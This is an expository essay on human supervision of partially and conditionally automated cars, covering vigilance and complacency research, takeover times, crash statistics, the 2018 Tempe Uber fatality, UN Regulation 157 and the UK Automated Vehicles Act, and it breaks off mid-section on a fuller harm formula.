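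This is reassuring for Level 3, at least over 25 minutes and with car-company employees mostly in their twenties and thirties. It is not very reassuring for Level 2, because the car told these drivers when to act, and a request can rouse a drowsy person. When a Level 2 system fails silently, the driver has to notice without any such request.

### Is passive monitoring restful?

Both accounts have to explain why people who seem to be doing nothing say it is hard. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured what drivers felt and what their bodies were doing at the same time. The 38 participants rode in a simulated automated car until a voice told them to take control, because of either a pedestrian in the road or a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Until then, they monitored the car, had a conversation, or did a "2-back" task, which involves listening to a series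 of items and comparing each with the one two places earlier. Every participant went through all six combinations of activity and hazard.

Participants rated the 2-back task lower than plain monitoring for mental demand, effort and frustration, and thought they had performed better, even though it ought to be the most tiring of the three. They also rated conversation as taking less effort than monitoring. The researchers recorded fewer bursts of sweat-gland activity, a sign of arousal, when participants had something else to do. In some conditions, a headband that measures blood oxygen at the front of the brain also showed less activity than during monitoring.

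Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring is a distinct, demanding state in which people wait anxiously for something that may never happen, with nothing definite to focus on. They link this to underload rather than exhaustion. An undemanding job could therefore be unpleasant, which would help explain why the questionnaire results have been so hard to reconcile.

The physical evidence is weaker than the ratings, though. Drivers had fewer skin responses with a secondary task, but not fewer per minute. The counts probably differed because the stretches of plain monitoring were longer, which gave drivers more time to produce responses regardless of what they felt. Dividing the estimated counts by the estimated rates gives roughly a minute and a half of plain monitoring before the pedestrian appeared, compared with less than a minute for the 2-back task.

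The brain measurements are ambiguous too. Only two of the four combinations with a secondary task differed from monitoring before the pedestrian event, and the researchers offer a rival explanation, that competing demands may have limited the usual rise in blood oxygen. The secondary tasks also made no difference to how long drivers took to complete the manoeuvre once they had begun it. So the claim that monitoring is demanding rests mainly on what participants said about it. And stretches this short say nothing about what happens after an hour. (Whether a secondary task could keep supervisors alert is a separate question, which depends on the task.)

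### From the clock to the road

A vigilance decrement found with clocks and flashing parked cars may not occur in ordinary driving. To examine this, Cabrall and colleagues listed 18 features of the classic vigilance task, such as a lone observer, rare signals, frequent irrelevant events and a long session. They then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving against the list. Some of these tasks used normal driving for both the signal and the response, such as braking for a hazard. Others added something foreign to driving, such as a light to answer with a button.

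The normal driving tasks shared an average of 36% of the classic features, while the other tasks shared 64%. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the well-known decrement and published tests of driving vigilance overlap little. By their rule, the button-press experiments with parked cars belong with the other tasks, so it is less surprising that those experiments reproduced the classic result.

Normal driving tasks may resemble Mackworth's clock more than the 36% suggests, because the publications did not specify another 46% of the tasks' features. Only about 18% of the features definitely differed from the classic task, compared with about 23% for the tasks with something foreign added. Nobody can tell how close the resemblance is without the missing details, some of which are basic. For example, the publications reported how often the signals occurred for only 21% of the normal driving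 tasks.

The most direct challenge comes from a study of people driving their own cars. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues analysed recordings from Teslas with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, which drove 34.8% of the miles. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on a judgment, and in every case they judged that the driver had anticipated it or responded in time.

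*MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly lower count of 8,682 situations. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of them and responded rapidly in 4.5%, with 4.9% classed as "other" and none as slow or missed. The absence of misses is hard to reconcile with the simulator result, in which fresh drivers missed one hazard in eight.

Part of the explanation is what the researchers counted. What they call "functional vigilance" includes a driver's judgement about when to use Autopilot, so someone who switches it off before a difficult junction counts as vigilant. That judgement is sensible to measure, and laboratory tasks leave it out. But the analysis started from disengagements, so it missed any case where a driver was looking at a phone while Autopilot dealt with a hazard unaided. Harmless lapses could therefore be common without appearing in the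 results. The recordings contained no crashes, so harmful lapses were missing too.

The drivers were not typical either. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* points out that the researchers recruited Tesla owners, partly through online forums, including one with a strongly pro-Tesla culture, and that the drivers knew they were on camera. These objections are reasonable, though the article's writer is an open critic of Tesla and of Fridman. He also credits the researchers with acknowledging several limitations themselves, including that safety problems might emerge over longer periods.

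The frequency of trouble is perhaps the most important difference. Rei gives the total distance as 323,384 miles, of which about 112,500 would have been under Autopilot. On Autopilot, a tricky situation came up roughly every 13 miles, or every 12 minutes at 65 miles an hour, and a disengagement about every six miles, so these drivers did not face a long uneventful run. The Drive reports that Fridman and colleagues thought Autopilot's imperfections might have helped, because drivers learned from them where it fails. The driver of a car that needs help only every 200 miles would have far fewer chances to learn this and more reason to stop checking, which is known as automation complacency.

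## Reliance on a machine that rarely fails

Checking a reliable machine less often is usually sensible. A factory operator should spend more time on the robot that keeps jamming than on the one that never does. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its real failure rate warrants because it has worked well so far. To prove complacency in this sense, a researcher would have to know how much checking the machine needed. Most experiments use a simpler measure, the number of failures people miss.

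### Steady machines and changeable ones

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do three jobs at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer: track a target by hand, manage the fuel, and supervise an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share that the routine caught was constantly high or constantly low for some people, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

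After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine that performed at a constant level were much worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose performance varied. This is slightly odd if complacency means misplaced faith in an excellent machine, because some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout. Perhaps people settle into a habit once a machine's performance stops changing, whether it is good or bad.

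When monitoring was their only job, people caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine was constant or changeable, so they could evidently see the failures. When they had two other jobs to do as well, they looked elsewhere. This is a problem for a factory operator who looks after several cells. Motorway drivers also take on competing tasks, such as using a phone or eating, and so lose the advantage they ought to have from only needing to watch the road.

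*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes a similar test with automatic emergency braking. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated suburb in a car whose brakes missed some threats, worked perfectly, or reacted to threats that weren't there. Drivers with the less sensitive brakes were more vigilant, and they did better when a potentially fatal failure came. Higher levels of automation made drivers do worse, whichever way the brakes erred. (The paper calls these cars Level 3, although the driver had to monitor for failures, as at Level 2.)

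The drivers were alert because their brakes had been missing things, and on a real road each miss could mean hitting someone. Carmakers would therefore be justified in building brakes that miss more pedestrians only if the extra vigilance prevented more harm than the extra failures caused.

### Looking at a hazard without acting

An inattentive driver may not see a hazard, and the obvious remedy is to make drivers look. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), all at Volvo Cars, tested how well this works in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They put 106 of the company's employees in a car that drove itself round a rural test track at about 70 kilometres an hour, following another car. After the self-driving car had driven nearly faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three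 seconds before reaching it.

In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 people that the car could manage the whole drive, but that they should still supervise it. The participants got no reminders to watch the road. More than a third of them looked away for over eight seconds at a time. The longest look away lasted almost 40 seconds and was directed at the middle of the steering wheel. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because the car braked by itself, but only one person had begun steering before it braked.

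In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, and all 76 participants got warnings if they looked away. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual about their responsibilities and the car's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually some days beforehand, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of these 60 also got reminders to hold the wheel.

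The reminders largely kept participants' eyes on the road, which they watched for an average of 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object. But 21 of the 76 (28%) still drove into it. Among those with the fuller training, nine of 30 crashed with reminders to hold the wheel and seven of 30 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In interviews, the people who crashed mostly said that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act. One recalled thinking that "it might handle this". A driver has to see the hazard and also predict how the car will respond. Someone who sees a rubbish bag and expects the car to brake has no reason to brake, and three seconds is too little time to find out that the car won't. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up during the drive can override what people learned in training.

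One visible failure did not prevent this, either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag, and six of the 16 drivers let it. Five of the 16 later hit the bag. Either they had regained their trust by then, or they did not think that a car that drifts out of its lane might also fail to stop for an obstacle.

There are reasons to discount the result somewhat:

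- People rated their trust after the event. Those who crashed gave higher ratings (an average of 6.2 out of 7, against 3.8 for the rest), but someone who has just driven into a bag may well reach for trust as an explanation.
- Inattention still played a part. In the third experiment, 38% of the people who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't.
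- No group met the same obstacles while driving by hand, so we don't know how many drivers would have hit a rubbish bag anyway.
- The targets were soft, two researchers were in the car, and Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than most people would.

Drivers who are looking at the road do not always act to avoid a crash, and some have hit things they were looking straight at.

### Four weeks with the same car

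Drivers can learn to trust automation in half an hour on a test track, but they own cars for years. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or other electronics, or to take both hands off the wheel. Adaptive cruise control, which handles speed and following distance but leaves the steering to the driver, had no such effect.

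The press account of the study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), was more dramatic. It came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, and first reported that disengagement more than doubled. IIHS then found errors in how analysts had coded the video and corrected the figures. After a month, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

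In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) looked at these ten drivers again and added 19 more. The table gives the percentage of motorway time each group spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
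|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first multitasked less with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, perhaps because they did not yet trust it, but later more than tripled their multitasking. Group C was busy with other tasks from the start.

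The last column is a reason for caution, since group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people. The figure of 17 for hands off the wheel is also less alarming because the behaviour was rare. In the later analysis, group A had both hands off for 0.5% of the time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second, and group B almost never let go.

Group C may be only an apparent exception. Its nine drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, while group A's averaged about 16 minutes in the whole month. If trust grows with hours of use rather than calendar time, group C could have gone through the same change within the first fortnight. But the difference could also be due to group C's newer software, or to its training, which emphasised the system's benefits while the other groups heard more about its limits.

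Nobody in this trial had to rescue the car from a sudden failure, so the figures show that people paid less attention but not that they would have missed a failure. Eating while the car steers may be a reasonable adjustment if the car very rarely needs help. Judging this requires knowing how often the car fails and how often the driver would miss a failure.

### The arithmetic of a human backup

Studies of other machines show the same trade-off. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 studies from aviation, process control and other supervisory work. The more of a task the automation did, the better people performed in routine operation, but the worse they understood the situation and recovered when something went wrong. The main harm appeared when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The meta-analysis examined how much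 the automation did, not how rarely it failed, but cars that do more of the driving also tend to fail less often.

A simple formula shows when the trade is worth making. Let f be the rate of failures that need a person to intervene, and m the chance that the supervisor misses one. Then

harm rate = f × m

Suppose engineers improve a self-driving car so that it needs a driver to intervene once in 100,000 miles instead of once in 1,000 (these numbers are invented). Its drivers become much less watchful.

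| | Old system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million miles (f) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of missing one (m) | 0.1% | 20% |
| Harmful events per million miles | 1 | 2 |

The machine is a hundred times better, and harm has doubled. The improvement breaks even when m rises by the same factor as f falls:

m₂ / m₁ = f₁ / f₂

Failures became 100 times rarer, so safety would have stayed the same if drivers had become 100 times as likely to miss one, a 10% chance. In the example they became 200 times as likely. If the chance of missing a failure, m, is proportional to (1/f)^a, where f is the failure rate, then harm is proportional to f^(1 − a). Rarer failures therefore reduce harm if a is below 1 and increase it if a is above 1.

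The harm from inattention is limited because m, the share of failures that drivers miss, cannot exceed 100%. A car that fails less than once in a million miles does less harm than the old system even if every driver is asleep. The danger arises when a car fails too rarely to keep people watching but still often enough to need them.

The formula counts all failures as equally harmful and leaves out drivers who intervene when they shouldn't. It also assumes that m depends only on watchfulness, but engineers tend to fix the common failures first, and those that remain may be stranger and harder to recognise. Even if a new system breaks even with the old one, it may be no safer than an ordinary driver in an ordinary car, which is the comparison most people care about.

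Nobody has measured how m changes with f at realistic failure rates. If a car failed once every 100,000 miles, a researcher would need ten million miles of driving to observe 100 failures. Experimenters therefore make failures far more frequent. Even in Victor's study, the "highly reliable" car encountered its obstacle after little more than 20 miles.

The existing measurements also disagree, which suggests that how often people miss a failure does not depend only on how often failures happen. The Tesla owners whom Fridman and colleagues recorded encountered problems roughly as often as Victor's drivers did, yet reviewers found no missed responses among them. The Tesla owners knew their cars' weak spots, whereas Victor's drivers had spent only half an hour in a car that made few mistakes or none, and then had three seconds to respond.

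The Tesla result is also weaker evidence of safety than zero misses might suggest. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. With no misses in roughly 112,500 miles on Autopilot, the true rate could be as high as 27 missed situations per million miles. Most of those would probably have ended harmlessly, but the study was too small to show that this kind of driving is safe.

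### What crash rates can show

If f × m cannot be worked out from its parts, one could try counting crashes. Manufacturers do this, and their figures look good. After a fatal Autopilot crash in March 2019, Tesla announced that "drivers supported by Autopilot are safer than those operating without assistance", provided that they use it properly and stay attentive. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020), an unpublished paper from the University of Waterloo, calls this claim irrelevant to a driver who has stopped paying attention. The objection is correct, because Tesla's claim assumes that m is small, which is in doubt.

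Insurers have less reason to overstate the technology's benefits. IIHS reported in 2020 that field tests suggested some safety benefit from adaptive cruise control, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring, which makes the system Level 2. In 2024, IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars that again found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is near and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver, has repeatedly reduced crashes.

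Both kinds of evidence suffer from confounding, because the drives being compared differ in more than the automation. The most important difference is road type. People use Level 2 systems largely on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads. Victor and colleagues quote Swedish figures of one severe or fatal car crash per 39.1 million kilometres on all roads, and one per 126 million on motorways. If drivers used a useless feature only on motorways, and its maker compared their crash rate with the rate for all Swedish traffic, the feature would appear to prevent 69% of severe or fatal crashes.

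Drivers and vehicles differ too. Buyers of expensive new cars tend to be older than the average driver, and their cars have better brakes, better crash protection and more warning systems. Drivers also switch the automation off in difficult weather or traffic, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. When Noah Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, adjusted Tesla's published figures for road type in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023), most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

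Insurance studies avoid some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without the feature, but they count a car with Pilot Assist as automated even when its owner is steering. The volunteers in Reagan's trial drove by hand for more than three-fifths of their motorway time, and motorways carry only about a third of American mileage. A real benefit or harm would be hard to detect in such diluted data.

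Crash investigations also cannot establish whether partial automation makes driving safer. Ian Reagan of IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash he had seen them examine. But these investigations leave out disengaged drivers who got home safely and attentive drivers whom the automation saved from a mistake. Nobody has shown that partial automation makes driving either safer or more dangerous overall.

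### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a future driverless taxi struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. DiMatteo and colleagues, citing the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), write that her hands were off the wheel and she was looking down just before the impact.

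According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms.

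Vasquez had spent about a third of the journey looking away from the road. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked after the car had hit Herzberg. Records from a streaming service showed her phone was playing a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device.

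Uber had removed several safeguards that might have compensated for an inattentive operator. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried a second person, who mainly recorded data, but Uber then decided that one person could do both jobs. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and nothing in the car alerted an operator who looked away from the road.

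The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

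### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish adapted the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest human, who had only limited control over it, while the technology's reputation survives intact. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

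The criminal outcome in Tempe fits her account well. Uber chose the software, the one-second delay, the use of a single operator and the lack of any check on that operator's attention, but only the operator was convicted. In the formula, the company controlled f and strongly influenced m. Complacency was also foreseeable, since researchers had been demonstrating it in experiments for 25 years.

But the case for holding Vasquez responsible is strong. She was paid to monitor a car that everyone knew was unfinished, unlike an ordinary buyer misled by a brand name. Automation complacency explains why people check less often, and perhaps why their minds wander, but it explains poorly why an operator would put on a television show. Punishing operators who do that may discourage others, and excusing anyone whose machine had worked well so far would excuse nearly every supervisor who ever caused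 harm.

These positions are compatible, because blaming one party does not require excusing the other. The NTSB, whose task is to prevent accidents rather than to punish, blamed the operator and the company in the same paragraph. If there was an injustice, it was that only the operator faced criminal charges. The prosecution also did little for safety. Convicting an operator gives other operators a reason to put their phones away, but it does not put a second person in the car or turn the Volvo's automatic braking back on.

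Elish's argument is more troubling when the human has done nothing obviously wrong. In Victor's last experiment, seven people drove into the obstacle, a rubbish bag, even though they had their hands on the wheel, were not watching television, and had been told in training that the car would not detect it. If the obstacle had been a pedestrian on a public road, each of them would have been the responsible driver.

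## Taking back control in time

The drivers who reached an obstacle on Volvo's test track had about three seconds to respond, and some spent that time waiting for the car to act. Even a driver who immediately decides to take over needs time to do it.

### From the warning to the first movement

When a Level 3 car beeps, a driver who is reading on a phone has to notice the beep, look up, and work out what is happening on the road. They also have to put the phone down, get their hands and feet to the controls, and choose between braking and steering. After they act, the car still has to slow down or settle into its lane.

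The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control. They describe an earlier experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the warning, especially when the arms had far to go. Reaching for the controls may also be partly a reflex, so a driver can have both hands on the wheel without yet knowing what the problem is. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cite two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios.

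Researchers usually treat takeover time as ending at the driver's first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. This may be well before the car is safe.

### With and without a request

When the car issues a takeover request, researchers time the driver's response from that moment. Without a request, the driver has to notice the failure, and researchers start timing when a hazard, such as a stopped car ahead, becomes visible.

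In the experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without a request, Zhang and colleagues found that a request shortened the average takeover time by 0.58 seconds. That figure probably understates the benefit, because the averages leave out anyone who never responded. Some of Victor's drivers, who got no request, hit the obstacle. A request probably helps most by getting a response from people who would otherwise not respond at all.

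Takeovers averaged 2.14 seconds in Level 2 experiments and 2.80 seconds in those at Level 3 and above. Comparing these averages is misleading because the experiments at higher levels more often gave drivers another task and allowed more time before a collision. The shorter average therefore doesn't show that Level 2 drivers are better prepared.

### What lengthens a takeover

The meta-analysis covers 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The overall mean is 2.72 seconds, but the averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

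The table shows how much various conditions changed the average takeover time within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 seconds |
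| Looking at a hands-free task instead of having no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, although some experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70.

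Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Someone with a minute to spare, for example, may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. Takeover times therefore partly reflect how quickly drivers choose to act, which makes it hard to say how long they need.

The effect of practice is more worrying. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several experimental conditions, and someone who has just had one takeover is ready for the next. The owner of a reliable car may drive for months before the first real takeover request, so the published averages are probably too fast for such a driver. On the other hand, most of the studies used simulators, where people may respond more slowly because they don't risk injury. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those cases probably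 involved test drivers, whose job was to watch for trouble, so they are weak evidence of how quickly ordinary owners would respond.

### Designing for the slow driver

Most people take over fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so takeover times are right-skewed. The review cites a study in which older drivers were reading when the car made a non-urgent takeover request. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

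If those times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, about 42% of drivers would take longer than the average. One in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in a hundred more than 10.3. A car that allowed 4.33 seconds would suit the average driver and be too quick for two drivers in every five. (Some of them might have hurried if the request had been urgent.)

Such a curve may leave out the most dangerous drivers. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their own averages cannot show what time budget is safe. A small experiment is unlikely to include the one driver in 10,000 who does not wake up.

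A time budget also has to cover what the driver does after taking over. The 2026 review therefore defines it as

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The reviewers subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that various studies recommended, and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

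This estimate is weaker than it looks. In eight of the eleven studies the review lists as examples, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. An experiment that compares only four and seven seconds cannot show whether nine would be better. The review also argues that a budget can be too long, because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm, though it has not yet fitted this relationship to data.

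### A stationary car at motorway speed

Basic physics puts a lower limit on the time budget. If a car travels at speed v, the driver takes t seconds to start braking, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 33.4 metres a second (74.7 miles an hour) needs about 80 metres to stop once the brakes are applied, assuming a braking rate of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The total distance is about 113 metres if the driver takes one second to take over, and about 163 metres if the driver takes 2.5 seconds.

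Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time budget, which is how long before reaching the stationary car, at the original speed, the request or visible failure has to come:

time budget = d/v = t + v/(2a)

At this speed the second term is about 2.4 seconds.

| Takeover time | Distance needed to stop | Time budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 113 metres | 3.4 seconds |
| 2.5 seconds | 163 metres | 4.9 seconds |
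| 7.8 seconds | 340 metres | 10.2 seconds |

The last row uses the slow reader from the log-normal example, the driver who takes 2.5 seconds. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², this driver needs 6.7 seconds instead of 4.9.

Taking over slightly late makes the crash much worse. If the driver who needs 163 metres to stop has only 113, the car hits the obstacle at about 59 miles an hour. Steering round the obstacle can take less room than stopping, but the driver has to check that the next lane is clear.

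### Fast responses and safe ones

Drivers take over faster when they have less time to do so. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds, and in 2.89 when they had seven. The drivers with five seconds were in more danger and had less time to understand it, so their faster response does not show that they did better. Several studies have found that such hurried responses include severe braking or steering.

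Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured the speed and quality of takeovers separately. Fifty-seven people in a simulator had seven seconds to take over and change lanes around a collision. Drivers with better situation awareness responded more quickly. How well they handled the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the extent to which their abilities exceeded the demands of the moment. So a car that makes its driver look up sooner may get a faster response, but a driver who already has too much to deal with may still handle the takeover badly.

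In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from real roads to study what happens after a driver takes over. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. They kept 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following traffic, and discarded planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers acted before the system disengaged. But the median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is one of the things that switches such systems off, so the figure is not evidence that drivers anticipated the problem. Because the recordings are timed from the disengagement, they also don't show how long drivers took to notice a problem.

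Time-to-collision is the time until a car would hit the one in front if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision in the five seconds after the takeover was below the lowest in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision fell until about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement.

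Most of them may still have braked well enough, because time-to-collision can keep falling at first even when the braking is hard enough to prevent a crash. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second. Steady braking at anything over 1.25 m/s², relative to the car in front, will prevent a collision, but time-to-collision will rise immediately only if the braking exceeds 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will therefore avoid a collision, although time-to-collision will fall before it rises. The recordings do show that danger often continues to build after a person takes control, so a car's collision-avoidance system should stay ready to help.

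### Level 3 and UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, states that driver assistance systems such as Level 2 systems bring "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

UN Regulation 157 covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, the type of Level 3 system that drives on motorways. While switched on, the system drives the car and must "manage all situations including failures", according to the copy published by MarkLines, an automotive information service. The original version of the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes a system with those limits as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. A later version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

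When the system approaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over. It must also suspend whatever the driver is watching on the car's own screens. The driver can still use a handheld phone, which the meta-analysis found to be among the largest causes of delay.

The car keeps driving itself during the request. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request began, normally slowing at no more than 4 m/s² until it stops with its hazard lights on. A severe fault in the car or the system can start the manoeuvre immediately. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the end of a permitted stretch of road, it has to make the request early enough for the car to stop before the event. At 130 km/h, ten seconds of driving followed by braking at 4 m/s² takes about 520 metres.

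In many takeover experiments, the driver has about seven seconds to take over, and the car hits a wreck if the driver fails. A car that complies with Regulation 157 is supposed to brake for the wreck on its own, so these experiments are harder on the driver than an approved Level 3 car should ever be. They are more relevant to Level 2, or to a Level 3 system that has not detected its own failure.

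Even so, the regulation's fallback is only as safe as the place where the car stops, which may be a live motorway lane.

### Why few drivers can buy one

Honda introduced the first Level 3 car in 2021, leasing about 100 in Japan. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, which at first worked only up to 60 km/h and later up to 95. BMW began offering a Level 3 option on its 7 Series in 2024.

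Carmakers have since become more cautious. Reuters reported in 2025 that Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 system because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot on its revised S-Class and shifted its focus to more capable Level 2 assistance. The press attributed the pause to low demand and high costs. General Motors still plans to introduce an eyes-off system in 2028. China approved two models in December 2025, but only for trials on set roads.

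A feature that only works in slow motorway traffic is commercially difficult because it saves its owner little effort, while the maker has to pay for extra sensors and backup systems and take responsibility for the driving. A Level 2 system works on many more roads and leaves the driver responsible, which makes it an attractive product even though it is more demanding to supervise.

### Who answers for the driving in Britain

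The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for the person on call. This is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to drive it but is not driving because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. They cannot be convicted of offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself, such as speeding or jumping a red light. The company behind the vehicle, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

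After a request to take control, this protection lasts until the user-in-charge does so or the transition period ends. They are then responsible for the driving as any driver would be, even if they have not touched the wheel. The vehicle must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

This sets a definite moment at which a person legally becomes the driver, although people come to understand a situation gradually. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds becomes the driver at that point, even if they haven't worked out the reason for the takeover request. The law therefore gives a cautious person some reason to use the whole period, provided the car keeps driving safely in the meantime.

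In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Britain already had an official list of self-driving vehicles under an Act of 2018. That Act makes insurers pay victims first when a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes the lane-keeping systems that fall under this scheme.

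### When the person causes the harm

A supervisor can also intervene when the machine was coping, or intervene in the wrong way. The earlier formula for harm, f × m, counts only the failures that people miss. A fuller version is

harm rate = f × m + i × k

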